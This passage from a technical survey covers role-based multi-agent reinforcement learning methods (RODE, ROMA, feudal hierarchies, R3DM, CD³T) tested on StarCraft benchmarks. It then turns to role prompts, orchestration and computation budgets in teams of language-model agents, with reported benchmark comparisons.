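In most of the teams described so far, people wrote the roles by hand, as in MOISE+MARL, or a program derived them from a model of the task. A learning algorithm can instead look for useful roles while the agents practise. But finding a good division of work may mean searching the space the division was meant to shrink. For example, an agent with 30 actions has about 3.4 × 10^13 ways to split them into three sets, one for each role, and testing a single split properly means training a whole team with it. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2020) warn in *RODE* that learning roles from scratch may therefore be no easier than learning without them.

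### Training and the StarCraft benchmark

Most of these methods use *centralised training with decentralised execution*. The algorithm can use every agent's observations and actions during training, but afterwards each agent must act using only its own history.

The usual test is the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of small battles in the video game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit and sees only its surroundings, and the game's built-in program controls the enemy. An agent can move in four directions, stop, or attack a particular enemy, and dead units have an action that does nothing. With n enemies, that makes n + 6 actions. On the corridor map, the agents control six Zealots against 24 Zerglings, so each agent has 30 actions.

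Several role methods build on *QMIX* (2018), which has no roles. Each agent has a network that estimates Qᵢ(τᵢ, a), the future reward from taking action a after history τᵢ. During training, a *mixing network* combines the agents' values into Q_tot, an estimate for the whole team. Its weights cannot be negative, so raising one agent's value never lowers the team's. The team therefore gets the highest Q_tot when each agent picks the action with its own highest value.

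QMIX's monotonicity constraint can mislead the agents, much as adding up separate values did in the maintenance problem. *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Harding and colleagues, 2021) gives a game in which two robots earn 12 if both choose the first action, −12 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. Robots trained with QMIX may learn to avoid the first action.

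### RODE: group the actions first

RODE ("roles to decompose") first groups actions that have similar effects, so it doesn't have to search for roles from scratch. It defines a role ρⱼ as a pair ⟨gⱼ, πⱼ⟩ of a subtask and a policy for it. The subtask gⱼ is the team's Dec-POMDP restricted to the agents that hold the role and to the role's own actions Aⱼ and observations Ωⱼ. Each agent holds one role at a time. The roles' action sets may overlap, and together they contain every action. Agents in the same role share its policy, so the number of policies to learn depends on the number of roles, not on the size of the team.

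In the first 50,000 steps of training, a network learns to turn each action a into a vector z(a) of 20 numbers. Two predictors use this vector, the agent's observation oᵢ and the other agents' actions a₋ᵢ to predict the agent's next observation oᵢ′ and the team's reward r. Training minimises the prediction error

Σ ‖p_o(z(aᵢ), oᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − oᵢ′‖² + λ Σ (p_r(z(aᵢ), oᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − r)²,

where p_o and p_r are the two predictors, the sums run over all agents, and λ sets the weight of the reward. Actions with similar effects end up with similar vectors.

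K-means clustering then sorts the vectors into groups, and each group becomes the action set of one role. Actions that fit no group go into every set. On the corridor map, the three groups were moving toward the enemy (north or east), moving away from it (south or west), and attacking. The sets stay the same for the rest of training.

A role selector, which all the agents share, gives each agent a role every c steps, usually every five. The vector for a role is the average of its actions' vectors,

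z(ρⱼ) = (1/|Aⱼ|) Σ z(a), summed over the actions a in Aⱼ.

The selector turns the agent's history into a vector h(τᵢ) of the same length, and the value of a role is the product

Qᵢ(τᵢ, ρⱼ) = h(τᵢ) · z(ρⱼ).

If all the agents chose roles separately, they might all attack the same type of enemy. A mixing network therefore combines the values of their roles, and training moves the combined value towards

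r_t + … + r_{t+c−1} + γ max Q_tot(s_{t+c}, ρ′),

which is the reward earned while the agents hold their roles plus the value of the best joint choice of roles ρ′ afterwards. Here γ is the discount factor.

The agent picks one action at a time from its role's set until the next selection, unlike an agent that has started a macro-action. Each role's policy computes its own vector hⱼ(τᵢ) from the history and estimates an action's value as hⱼ(τᵢ) · z(a). A second mixing network trains these policies in the same way, one step at a time.

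### Why smaller action sets help exploration

A rough calculation for the corridor map shows how this changes what agents try. When no enemy is within range, a Zealot can move in four directions or stop. If it chooses at random, it will move north or east five times in a row about once in 98 tries. All six Zealots will do so together about once in 870 billion tries. If one of three roles contains only those two moves and each Zealot picks a role at random, all six will pick that role, and so make the same manoeuvre, once in 729 tries.

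On this map, the Zealots lose if the Zerglings surround them, so they have to move to the edges or a narrow passage before they fight. Wang and colleagues report that earlier methods learned only to attack immediately, which earns some reward for the damage dealt. RODE's agents learned to move first, with one of them drawing away most of the enemies. They chose the two movement roles more often as they explored, then less often as their strategy settled.

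RODE was compared with five other methods, including QMIX, on all 14 SMAC maps. After two million steps, it had the best median win rate on ten maps, including all nine that the benchmark classes as hard or super hard. On the five easy maps, RODE usually needed more training than the other methods, probably because agents can win there without much exploration.

Wang and colleagues then removed parts of the method on the three most difficult maps:

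| Version | What remains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No action vectors in the selector and policies | Hierarchy and small action sets | Close to full RODE |
| Every role has every action | Hierarchy and action vectors | Clearly worse than small action sets |
| Every role has every action, no action vectors | Hierarchy alone | About the same as QMIX |
| Random action sets | Hierarchy, action vectors and arbitrary sets | No better than QMIX |

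Most of the gain therefore came from the smaller action sets, which helped only when each set grouped actions with similar effects. The hierarchy by itself contributed little to the gain.

RODE can also transfer what it has learned to a larger battle. Each new enemy adds an attack action, which RODE places in the same sets as existing actions with similar effects. Without further policy training, a team trained on the corridor map still won half its games when it had three times as many agents.

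### Roles that leave every action open

*ROMA* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2020) had earlier represented roles as points in a three-dimensional space. At each step, a network uses the agent's observation to compute a normal distribution over this space and draws a role from it. Another network converts the role into the parameters of the agent's policy. Agents with similar roles therefore behave alike and learn from each other's experience.

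Nothing in this design guarantees that the roles will be useful, so ROMA adds two terms to the ordinary learning error L_TD:

L = L_TD + λ_I L_I + λ_D L_D.

ROMA's loss term L_I is small when an agent's past behaviour reveals its role, so minimising it makes roles less likely to change at every step. A second term, L_D, is small when any two agents have either similar roles or clearly different behaviour. Without both terms, ROMA did worse than QMIX on two of three maps. Most of the improvement from adding them came from L_D.

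ROMA's only restriction is that agents with similar roles have similar policies. It removes no actions, and an agent may change roles at any step. ROMA outperformed QMIX and four other methods in the tests reported in its own paper, but RODE later beat it on all the hard and super hard maps. This fits the finding that most of RODE's gain came from smaller action sets.

### Managers that set the workers' rewards

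*Feudal* methods restrict what an agent values. Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton published the original single-agent version in 1993. In it, a manager sets goals for a worker and hides the task's reward from it. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017) relaxes this by letting the worker keep the task's reward and adding a bonus for following the manager's directions.

Ahilan and Dayan (2019), in *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, have one manager direct several workers. Only the manager earns the team's reward. It sends each worker a message that selects a goal, and the worker's reward depends on how close it gets to that goal. In their main test, the manager is a speaker that knows which landmark each listener should go to but cannot move, and the workers are listeners that can move but do not know their targets.

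The table compares this method with two that give all agents the team's reward. MADDPG trains the agents with shared information, while DDPG trains each on its own information. Rewards closer to zero are better.

| Listeners | Landmarks | Feudal | MADDPG | DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −6.63 | −6.58 | −14.26 |
| 1 | 12 | −7.79 | −15.96 | −19.32 |
| 5 | 6 | −7.17 | −18.47 | −19.73 |
| 10 | 6 | −8.96 | −19.80 | −21.19 |

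The hierarchy did no better than MADDPG in the smallest problem, but much better when there were more listeners or landmarks. With ten listeners, the other two methods did worse than agents that went to the centre of the landmarks, which scored −18.95. When ten listeners share a reward, each can learn little from it about the effect of its own move, whereas a feudal worker's reward depends on its own position.

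The manager also had to keep each goal for several steps. When it could change goals at every step, the method did about as well as MADDPG.

Workers keep all their actions, but people chose the manager and the goals it could set. The team cannot learn a division of work that needs any other goal. Workers rewarded only for reaching their own goals may also get in each other's way, as in any solution that is only recursively optimal. In another test, Ahilan and Dayan therefore gave workers a separate penalty for collisions.

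### R3DM: roles that predict future behaviour

In *R3DM*, Goel, Omama and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier methods for inferring roles only from what agents have already done. For example, two drones with almost identical histories are likely to get the same role and both fly to one of two fires, the same crowding as in the firefighting experiments. R3DM instead learns roles that affect what an agent does next.

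It does this by maximising the *mutual information* between an agent's role and its future behaviour, which measures how much knowing one helps to predict the other. This quantity is too hard to compute directly, so Goel and colleagues derive a lower bound with two parts.

The first part links roles to past behaviour, using a technique from an earlier method called ACORM. The algorithm groups agents with similar histories, then trains a network to give agents in the same group similar role vectors and agents in different groups dissimilar ones.

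The second part becomes a bonus that the algorithm adds to the team's reward during training. One component rewards roles that change an agent's choice of action. It equals

Σ p(a | τ, z) × ln [p(a | τ, z) / p(a | τ)],

summed over the actions a, where p(a | τ, z) is the probability of action a given the agent's history τ and role z, and p(a | τ) is the average over all the agents' roles. If one drone's role sends it to the left-hand fire with probability 0.9 and the other's with probability 0.1, the average is 0.5 and each drone's bonus is about 0.37. If the roles made no difference, the bonus would be zero.

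The other component rewards roles that change what the agent will see. Two models predict the next observation, but only one receives the role, and the bonus is higher when that model predicts better than the other.

R3DM therefore changes which policies earn the most reward during training without excluding any. If its bonus is too large, agents could learn to behave distinctively at the expense of winning. Goel and colleagues report a related problem with CDS, a method that rewards every agent for behaving differently from the others. In their tests, its agents learned fragmented behaviour that did not help them coordinate.

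R3DM improved final win rates by up to 20 percent in a comparison with QMIX, CDS, ACORM and three other methods on six hard and super hard SMAC maps, with five training runs each. The gains were clearest on the most difficult maps. Without the bonus, R3DM is the same as ACORM. With the bonus but without the grouping technique, it still beat ACORM, so the link to future behaviour explains much of the gain.

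Predicting two steps ahead worked no better than predicting one, and predicting five or ten made the results worse, probably because errors accumulated. The models also ignore the other agents' actions, which affect what an agent will see.

### CD³T: learning action effects with a diffusion model

In *Conditional Diffusion Model for Multi-Agent Dynamic Task Decomposition*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) keep RODE's overall design but argue that its simple network cannot represent the effects of actions well enough. Their method, CD³T, uses a *diffusion model*, a kind of network that learns to recover data from random noise and is best known for generating images.

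CD³T starts with an action's vector z₀ and adds noise ε to it in a series of stages. After stage k, the vector is

z_k = √ᾱ_k z₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_k) ε,

where ᾱ_k shrinks towards zero as k increases. The network has to work out which noise was added, given z_k, the agent's observation and the other agents' actions. Its error is

‖ε − ε̂(z_k, k, oᵢ, a₋ᵢ)‖²,

where ε̂ is the network's estimate. Training combines this error with RODE's error in predicting observations and rewards. The vectors therefore have to reflect both an action's effects and the situation in which an agent takes it.

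After 50,000 steps, CD³T groups the vectors into subtasks and stops using the diffusion model. A selector then assigns each agent a subtask every five steps. The mixing network also starts using the subtasks to estimate how much each agent contributed to the team's result.

Zhu and colleagues compared CD³T with nine other methods, including QMIX, RODE and ACORM, on eight SMAC maps and on a foraging game in which agents must combine their strengths to collect food. CD³T had the highest or nearly the highest win rate on every SMAC map, with its main advantage on the super hard ones. Zhu and colleagues present these results as learning curves and do not state an overall margin. Of the versions of CD³T they tried, the one with a simple network in place of the diffusion model had the lowest win rates.

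Zhu and colleagues put ACORM at a disadvantage in their comparison by letting it regroup the agents only once, when it normally does so at every step. They did this to save computation and to match their own method, but ACORM's performance collapsed on nearly all the maps. RODE also did badly on super hard maps where it had led in the paper that introduced it. Goel and colleagues warn that results from different versions of StarCraft are not comparable, so a method's ranking can depend on who ran the test and how.

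### Results on the harder benchmark

On the original maps, every battle begins with the same units in the same places, so agents can learn a division of work that suits only that opening. *SMACv2* (2022) introduced a harder version that draws the units and their starting positions at random for each battle (*Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The reward is unchanged, according to *HiComm* (2026), which uses roles to organise communication. *HiComm* adds each unit's type to what the agent observes, because an agent's type can now change between battles.

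The role methods lead in their own SMACv2 tests, but less clearly than on the original maps:

| Method | Battle | Result |
|---|---|---|
| R3DM | 5 against 5 | Win rate level with ACORM for two of StarCraft's three races, higher for the third |
| R3DM | 10 against 11 | Slightly ahead for two races, but no method made much progress |
| CD³T | 10 against 10 | Best overall for all three races, with one rival close behind for two of them |

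Methods without roles also do well. *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025) trains agents to reach a goal state and compares them with MAPPO, a widely used method without roles. Its agents won more often than MAPPO's with ten agents per team, but less often with five. The tests of R3DM and CD³T did not compare them with MAPPO or with each other, so it is unclear which of these methods is best on SMACv2.

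### Action sets fixed early in training

RODE fixes its action sets after 50,000 steps, or 2.5 percent of a two-million-step training run. By then the agents have seen little skilled play, and on three of the hardest maps they still choose about 90 percent of their actions at random. An action that matters only late in a well-fought battle could end up in the wrong set. Goel and colleagues argue that fixed sets prevent agents from coordinating effectively.

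RODE's action sets together contain every action, so an agent can reach any action after at most c steps by changing roles. Between role changes, it cannot mix actions from different sets, so it may be unable to shoot, step back and shoot again on successive steps. Wang and colleagues found that the value of c strongly affected the results, although five or seven steps usually worked well.

They also report that the effects of actions were quick to learn and that the groups were similar across training runs. CD³T fixes its sets just as early and succeeds, which suggests that early grouping can work. But neither team compared fixed sets with sets that the algorithm updates later, which would directly measure the loss from fixing them early. Random sets failed, which shows that a bad grouping removes RODE's advantage.

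### Network size and tuning

Role methods usually have larger networks than QMIX, and a larger network can improve performance by itself. Hu and colleagues raised QMIX's win rate by 18 percent on one super hard map just by widening its network. ROMA still did better than a version of QMIX with about as many parameters. RODE has 71,300 parameters and QMIX has 46,300, but a version of RODE that kept only the hierarchy did no better than QMIX, so extra capacity is unlikely to explain RODE's gain. CD³T has 128,200 parameters while it uses the diffusion model and 73,200 afterwards, so its lead over RODE does not come from a much larger final network.

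Tuning is a more serious objection. Hu and colleagues tuned QMIX separately for each map. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, tested MAPPO, which improves the agents' policies directly and uses information about the whole battle only during training. The table gives median win rates in percent on the five super hard maps. The map names show the numbers and types of units on each side.

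| Map | RODE | MAPPO, same amount of practice | MAPPO, longer training | QMIX, untuned | QMIX, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 65.6 | 93.8 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 6h vs 8z | 78.1 | 78.1 | 88.3 | 0 | 93 |
| 3s5z vs 3s6z | 96.8 | 75.0 | 84.4 | 3 | 93 |
| 27m vs 30m | 96.8 | 93.8 | 93.8 | 56 | 100 |
| MMM2 | 89.8 | 51.6 | 90.6 | 98 | 100 |

MAPPO matched or beat RODE on ten of the 14 maps with the same amount of training. Agents can therefore win these battles without roles, and comparing a role-based method with an untuned one can greatly overstate the benefit of roles.

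Wang and colleagues took some care over this, using the other methods' own code and settings and giving every method a longer period of exploration on three of the hardest maps. Hu and colleagues found that the longer exploration alone raised QMIX's win rate by 38 percent on one of these maps. The tuned figures for QMIX also favour it, since they are the best results from settings chosen for each map.

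RODE's ablations remain good evidence that smaller action sets helped within its design, because the other settings stayed the same. They do not show that smaller sets would improve a well-tuned QMIX or MAPPO. On the corridor map, the gap between RODE and tuned QMIX could come from the restriction, too little training or poorer settings, so it does not measure how much value the restriction loses.

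### Whether these are roles in the ordinary sense

Some learned roles resemble jobs. On the MMM2 map, a team has one Medivac, which heals the others, and two kinds of fighter. ROMA first learned a separate role for the Medivac, at about the time the team started winning. It later learned separate roles for the two kinds of fighter. In one battle, a unit on a team trained with R3DM lured three enemies away while its teammates split into two groups to attack the rest.

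Other learned roles are harder to recognise as jobs. Moving north or east is more a direction than a job, though it was useful on the corridor map. In a battle between identical units, ROMA's roles depended at first on each unit's location and later on its remaining health, with a separate role for dead units. Because an agent's role changed with its health, it had no lasting place in the team.

Whether people can name a learned role may not matter for learning, since the restriction can speed up the search either way. It does matter to anyone who wants to inspect a team, correct one role or give it to another agent. People still choose the number of roles in RODE, R3DM and CD³T. The descriptions of luring, healing and retreating come from the researchers' own reading of selected battles, not from tests of whether independent observers would identify the same roles.

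## Roles and hierarchies in teams of language-model agents

In teams of language-model agents, a role is usually a written instruction, not a set of actions or a list of numbers as in the StarCraft teams. Each agent is a language model that reads its input, calls a tool such as a web search, reads the result and continues until it has finished. Often one agent, the *orchestrator*, divides the task among other agents, called workers, and combines their results.

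### What an orchestrator can restrict

In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), the orchestrator gives each worker it creates a subgoal, a *context* (the text the worker can read), a set of tools and a budget. The worker can use only those tools, plus a "submit" action that ends its work and returns a result. *AOrchestra* (2026) similarly defines a worker by its instruction, context, tools and underlying model. The designer of a team also decides which agents can message each other.

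Most of these limits have counterparts in decision-theoretic planning. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent by a rule that maps its history of actions and observations to its next tool call. This rule has the same form as a local policy.

| What the design sets | Counterpart in a Dec-POMDP | Effect on the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Actions | Software blocks every other tool |
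| Context | Observations | The worker cannot use what it cannot read |
| Budget | Horizon | The worker has to stop |
| Permitted contacts | Communication between agents | The worker can learn only from some teammates |
| Role description | None | Some actions become more likely and others less |

A worker that makes ten tool calls can follow about 1.1 trillion different sequences of tools if it has 16 to choose from, but only about a million if it has four. These counts are less informative than the ones for Dec-Tiger because the worker also writes the text input to each tool. For example, a worker with only a command line can run almost any program.

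Limiting which agents can message each other can help or harm a team, depending on the task. In *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026) tested teams of up to 100 agents. When all the agents had to agree on one value, they did so consistently only if every agent could message every other. When 50 agents had to form pairs, fully connected teams scored 0.24 and a hierarchy scored 0.80. However, the fully connected teams had only three rounds of messages, while the hierarchy had 13, so the number of contacts may not fully explain the difference.

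### Why a role prompt leaves the policy space intact

An agent told to act as a tester and leave the code alone can still change the code if it has an editing tool. The prompt only makes this less likely. As long as every action has a nonzero probability, every policy remains possible, and the value loss in the formal sense is zero. Role prompts therefore resemble the incentives in MOISE+MARL at a hardness of 0. The designer has to remove the editing tool to rule out edits.

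The same prompt can also affect models differently. Orogat and colleagues gave an agent a tool for looking up prices while it planned a trip. When the instructions described the tool as optional, an agent running GPT-4o-mini never called it and produced no valid plan. When the instructions described it as the way to obtain prices, the agent called it and finished the task. Claude Opus 5 called the tool under both instructions. A designer who needs a step to happen can build it into the workflow, so that software runs it whatever the model chooses.

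Nobody searches the joint policies of such a team, which is also a difference. A language model has already learned how to behave in training, and a prompt selects one version of that behaviour. The search is over prompts, tools and ways to divide the task, and the number of options can be small. In *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026), the orchestrator picks one of eight roles or stops, at most five times per problem, which gives 37,449 possible sequences. This number does not indicate how good the workers' answers will be, so experiments have to measure that for the whole team. Their results combine any value loss with the models' own mistakes.

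### One question passes through a team

Akay, Kartal and colleagues (2026), in *SPD-RAG*, describe a team that gives each document its own worker. Suppose a user asks which of eleven companies had the steepest fall in profit margin, and why. The team would answer from the companies' annual reports as follows:

1. The orchestrator turns the question into a list of things to extract, such as revenue and profit for the past two years, and writes a few sentences of guidance for the final merge. Every worker receives the question and the same list. If the list leaves out changes in accounting rules, the workers may leave them out too.
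2. Each worker searches its own report, up to five times. A search returns at most five passages of about 1,000 *tokens*, which are pieces of text such as short words or parts of words. The worker never sees a passage that no search returns, and it cannot check an odd figure against another company's report.
3. The worker sends on a written summary and a score for how relevant its document is. The passages stay behind, along with any doubts the worker did not write down.
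4. A final model merges the summaries into an answer. If a figure is missing, this model cannot tell whether the company left it out of the report or the worker left it out of the summary.

Akay and colleagues tested the team on 102 questions about financial reports and academic papers, each with 200,000 to 250,000 tokens of source text. Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 100. The team scored 58.1, compared with 68.0 for a single model that read everything and 33.0 for a standard method that searches all the documents together. The team cost 38 percent as much to run as the single model. But its workers used a cheaper model than the one that read everything, so the 10-point gap includes their weaker reading as well as the losses at each handover.

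Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a general argument for why handovers lose information. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full text and M the messages that the workers write from it. The *data processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory, states that

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I is mutual information, the measure that R3DM uses for roles. An ideal reader of the full text therefore makes no more errors than an ideal reader of the messages.

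Real models often overlook facts in long or confusing texts. Tran and Kiela tested this by replacing part of the text with random tokens. When they replaced 30 percent, a single agent did better than a team that worked in steps, but when they replaced 70 percent, the team did better. Leaving out information can therefore be useful. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says its workers compress information by each exploring part of a subject in its own context and passing on only the most important findings (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison).

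The inequality also assumes that the single agent could have read everything in the messages. It does not apply if workers use their tools to collect facts that a single agent would not have had time to find.

### Tasks that divide and tasks that do not

Kim and colleagues compared five arrangements:

- a single agent;
- *independent* workers, who never communicate and whose outputs another agent joins together;
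- a *centralised* team, in which an orchestrator exchanges messages with the workers;
- a *decentralised* team, in which all the agents discuss the task over several rounds;
- a *hybrid* team, which has an orchestrator and some direct exchanges between workers.

The experiments covered 260 combinations of arrangement, model and benchmark, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every arrangement had the same tools and task prompts, and an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. The table shows changes relative to the single agent's success rate.

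| Task | Single agent's success rate | Independent workers | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
| Fixing software faults | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |

The decentralised team did best on web research (+9.2 percent) and office tasks (+5.6 percent). Across all benchmarks and team types, the average change was −0.3 percent.

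Records of individual runs help explain the two extremes. To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one worker to look up the recipe, another to handle the inventory and a third to craft the wall, although the look-up was instant and everyone could see the inventory. The first two jobs produced only messages. In the financial task, one worker could study regulation and news, another company filings and a third the effect on operations, and none had to wait for the others. A single agent worked through the same sources one at a time and covered less.

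How hard a task is for a single agent does not explain these results. Single agents did about equally well on financial analysis and command-line tasks, but adding an orchestrator raised success by 81 percent on financial analysis and lowered it by 19 percent on command-line tasks. The command-line and software results are less certain because each combination covered only 20 tasks, and the margin of error was typically 20 percentage points either way.

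Kim and colleagues also propose that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45 percent of tasks. This rule fits 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark for software and command-line tasks. It fails on the office tasks, where the decentralised team improved on a single agent's success rate of 63 percent. The statistical effect behind the rule is also not significant after correcting for either the number of effects tested or the small number of benchmarks.

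They also found that errors multiplied 17.2-fold with independent workers but only 4.4-fold with an orchestrator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause. The share of tasks that failed rose much less, by a factor of roughly 1.1 to 1.3.

### Unequal computation

A team usually reads and writes more text than a single agent, which might do as well if it used the same amount. In Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system*, from 2025, a team with Claude Opus 4 as orchestrator and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as workers did 90.2 percent better than Opus 4 alone on the company's own research tests. In one test, the team found all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, while the single agent searched slowly and failed. Anthropic attributes the teams' success mainly to using enough tokens. According to Constellation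 Research, Anthropic's single agents use about four times as many tokens as a chat and its teams about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent.

*When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (2026) distinguishes two questions that such comparisons can answer. Giving every arrangement the same budget shows which makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation, while running each as designed shows whether the extra accuracy is worth the extra computation. Anthropic's result bears on the second question.

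Tran and Kiela studied the first, using questions that require several linked facts. They compared a single agent with five kinds of team and limited the total number of tokens that the agents could use for reasoning. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers for three of these teams, across two sets of questions and four models. In the sequential team, each worker passes its intermediate results to the next. The team with roles has two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic, and each receives the whole question.

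| Reasoning tokens allowed | Single agent | Sequential team | Team with roles | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 36.3 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 36.5 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 39.8 | 40.3 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.3 | 42.0 |

With 100 tokens, no arrangement could reason properly. The single agent did best at every higher budget, but its lead over debate and the team with roles almost disappeared at 10,000 tokens. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model tested, debate scored higher than the single agent on the harder questions at every budget, with a gap of 5 percentage points at 5,000 tokens.

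The agents did not have to use all the tokens they were allowed. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, single agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 260 tokens of visible reasoning, while sequential teams wrote more than 500 and still answered fewer questions correctly. Of 1,175 questions, 124 were answered correctly only by the single agent and 72 only by the team. In 23 of those 124 cases, the team had written the correct answer in its reasoning but left it out of its final answer, a kind of loss that a handover can cause.

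Two other tests suggest that the extra computation often helps little. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) describes an automatic search that improved both a single agent and a team without retraining the model. With the same number of model calls, the team did 1.5 percentage points better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the team had two to three times as much computation, it and the single agent both succeeded on 73.9 percent of tasks.

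In *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model*, Cai, Xian and colleagues (2026) report that a centralised team running DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 68.17 across five benchmarks. A single agent averaged 66.68 at about a sixth of the cost. With a better prompt, the single agent scored 68.25, slightly more than the team, and its cost stayed about the same.

Unequal computation may also explain a disagreement about command-line tasks. Kim and colleagues found that an orchestrator lowered success on these tasks. In *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Sander, Pan and colleagues (2026) used the same family of tasks with GPT-5-mini and found that accuracy rose as the team grew from one agent to three and then five. But computation grew roughly in proportion to team size, whereas Kim and colleagues meant to hold it fixed. Sander and Pan's teams also worked differently, with a tester that could send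 a solution back to the agent that wrote it.

Even Kim and colleagues' budgets may not have been entirely equal. Their centralised teams and single agents had almost the same average success rate, but the single agents had about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens. This implies that the teams used about three times as many tokens in total, perhaps because the budget covered reasoning but not messages. Extra tokens could therefore explain some of the teams' gain in financial analysis, but not their losses in Minecraft.

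### What counts as a role

In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) argues that designers should not assign roles at all. The paper reports more than 25,000 runs, although its breakdown adds up to 20,810. In the main comparison, 16 agents worked on invented business and technical tasks with several phases that depended on one another, such as planning a company's move to a new security system. Under central assignment, a coordinator gave each agent a role and the agents all worked at the same time. Under the alternative, the agents took turns in a fixed order. Each read what the earlier agents had produced, then chose its own role or decided to contribute nothing. A language model graded the results on a scale from 0.25 to 1.

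| Model | Self-chosen roles, fixed order | Roles from a coordinator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.875 | 0.767 | +14.1% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.829 | 0.738 | +12.4% |
| GLM-5 | 0.800 | 0.713 | +12.2% |

In this comparison, the agents that chose their own roles had also read all the earlier work, while those with assigned roles worked without seeing each other's results. The gain could therefore come from the extra information rather than the freedom to choose.

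A smaller test by Dochkina with eight agents comes closer to isolating the effect of letting agents choose their roles. With free rather than fixed roles, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose 3.5 percent, from 0.574 to 0.594, while GLM-5's fell 9.6 percent, from 0.574 to 0.519. GLM-5 had gained 12 percent in the main comparison, so much of that gain probably came from reading the other agents' work. In an early trial with GPT-4.1-mini, agents that took turns scored 0.724, while agents that chose their roles at the same time, seeing only records of past tasks, scored 0.503. Because they couldn't see each other's current work, several of the latter often chose the same role.

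Computation was unequal here as well. With DeepSeek v3.2, the agents that took turns used about 47,000 tokens per task. The coordinator's team used about 28,000 (estimated from its score per 1,000 tokens), partly because the coordinator left some agents idle. All the teams had at least four agents, so the study does not show whether a single agent would have done as well.

Orogat and colleagues varied the contents of a role description. They asked an agent running GPT-4o-mini to write programs that learn to classify data, then ran each program and measured its accuracy. Some prompts gave the agent a job title, such as data scientist or engineer, while others gave it a written procedure based on how experts work, or a tool that describes the data. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100. The last two columns are for agents without a job title.

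| Dataset | No role | Job title | Expert procedure | Data-description tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiFi | 37.3 | 37.3 | 67.0 | 62.0 |
| EU-IT | 35.0 | 34.8–35.0 | 36.8 | 25.6 |
| Yelp | 41.9 | 41.9 | 96.0 | 40.8 |
| Volkert | 65.3 | 65.0–65.8 | 94.6 | 64.6 |

Job titles made almost no difference. The procedure helped a great deal on three datasets and only slightly on the fourth. Adding a job title to it raised the Yelp score to 100. Perfect predictions of star ratings are unusual, so a column in the data may have revealed the ratings. Each configuration also ran only once.

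This test used single agents, so it does not show whether different titles help a team divide its work. It does suggest why role prompts vary so much in their effect. A procedure specifies the agent's next step, much as a method in a task network does, whereas a job title leaves the agent to decide how to work. This distinction also helps reconcile the two studies. Dochkina's agents named their own jobs after reading the work so far, and neither study compared self-chosen roles with a good written procedure.

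Software enforces the authority of some roles. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026), a manager can reject a worker's output and require a revision, up to twice per run. In the flat version of the team, the same agent can only comment. The paper calls the existing evidence on flat and hierarchical teams contradictory. One earlier study found that flat teams did better on commonsense and social reasoning, and another found that the better form depended on the agents' traits. Comparisons may be measuring different things if they use "hierarchy" both for teams whose manager can require revisions and for teams whose manager can only comment.

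### How model strength changes the result

Dochkina concludes that stronger models gain more from freedom, while Kim and colleagues conclude that they gain less from teamwork. Both conclusions can be true, because a weak model may be unable to choose a useful role or follow the team's rules, and a strong model may not need a team for a task it can already do.

Orogat and colleagues found both effects when they required models to write a plan in a fixed format before each answer. Qwen-7B, a small model, broke the format on 84.7 percent of school mathematics problems, and its accuracy fell from 13.0 to 3.4 percent. Claude Opus 5 never broke the format, but its accuracy barely changed, from 97.7 to 97.1 percent, and it took 15 times as long. Sander and colleagues likewise report that larger teams helped only when the underlying model was capable enough, and that performance fell again at seven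 agents, partly because runs ended before the agents had finished.

A team can also use a different model for each role. In web research tests by Kim and colleagues, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one, with models from all three companies. Cai and colleagues searched jointly for the best prompt and model for each role. Their mixed team scored 70.40, about 2 points more than the best single agent, at nearly the same cost. It was ahead on three benchmarks and behind on two, including programming. The centralised team that used the strongest model in every role scored lower than the mixed team, so the mixed team's advantage comes from fitting models and prompts to roles as well as from dividing the work.

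### Software teams that run for weeks

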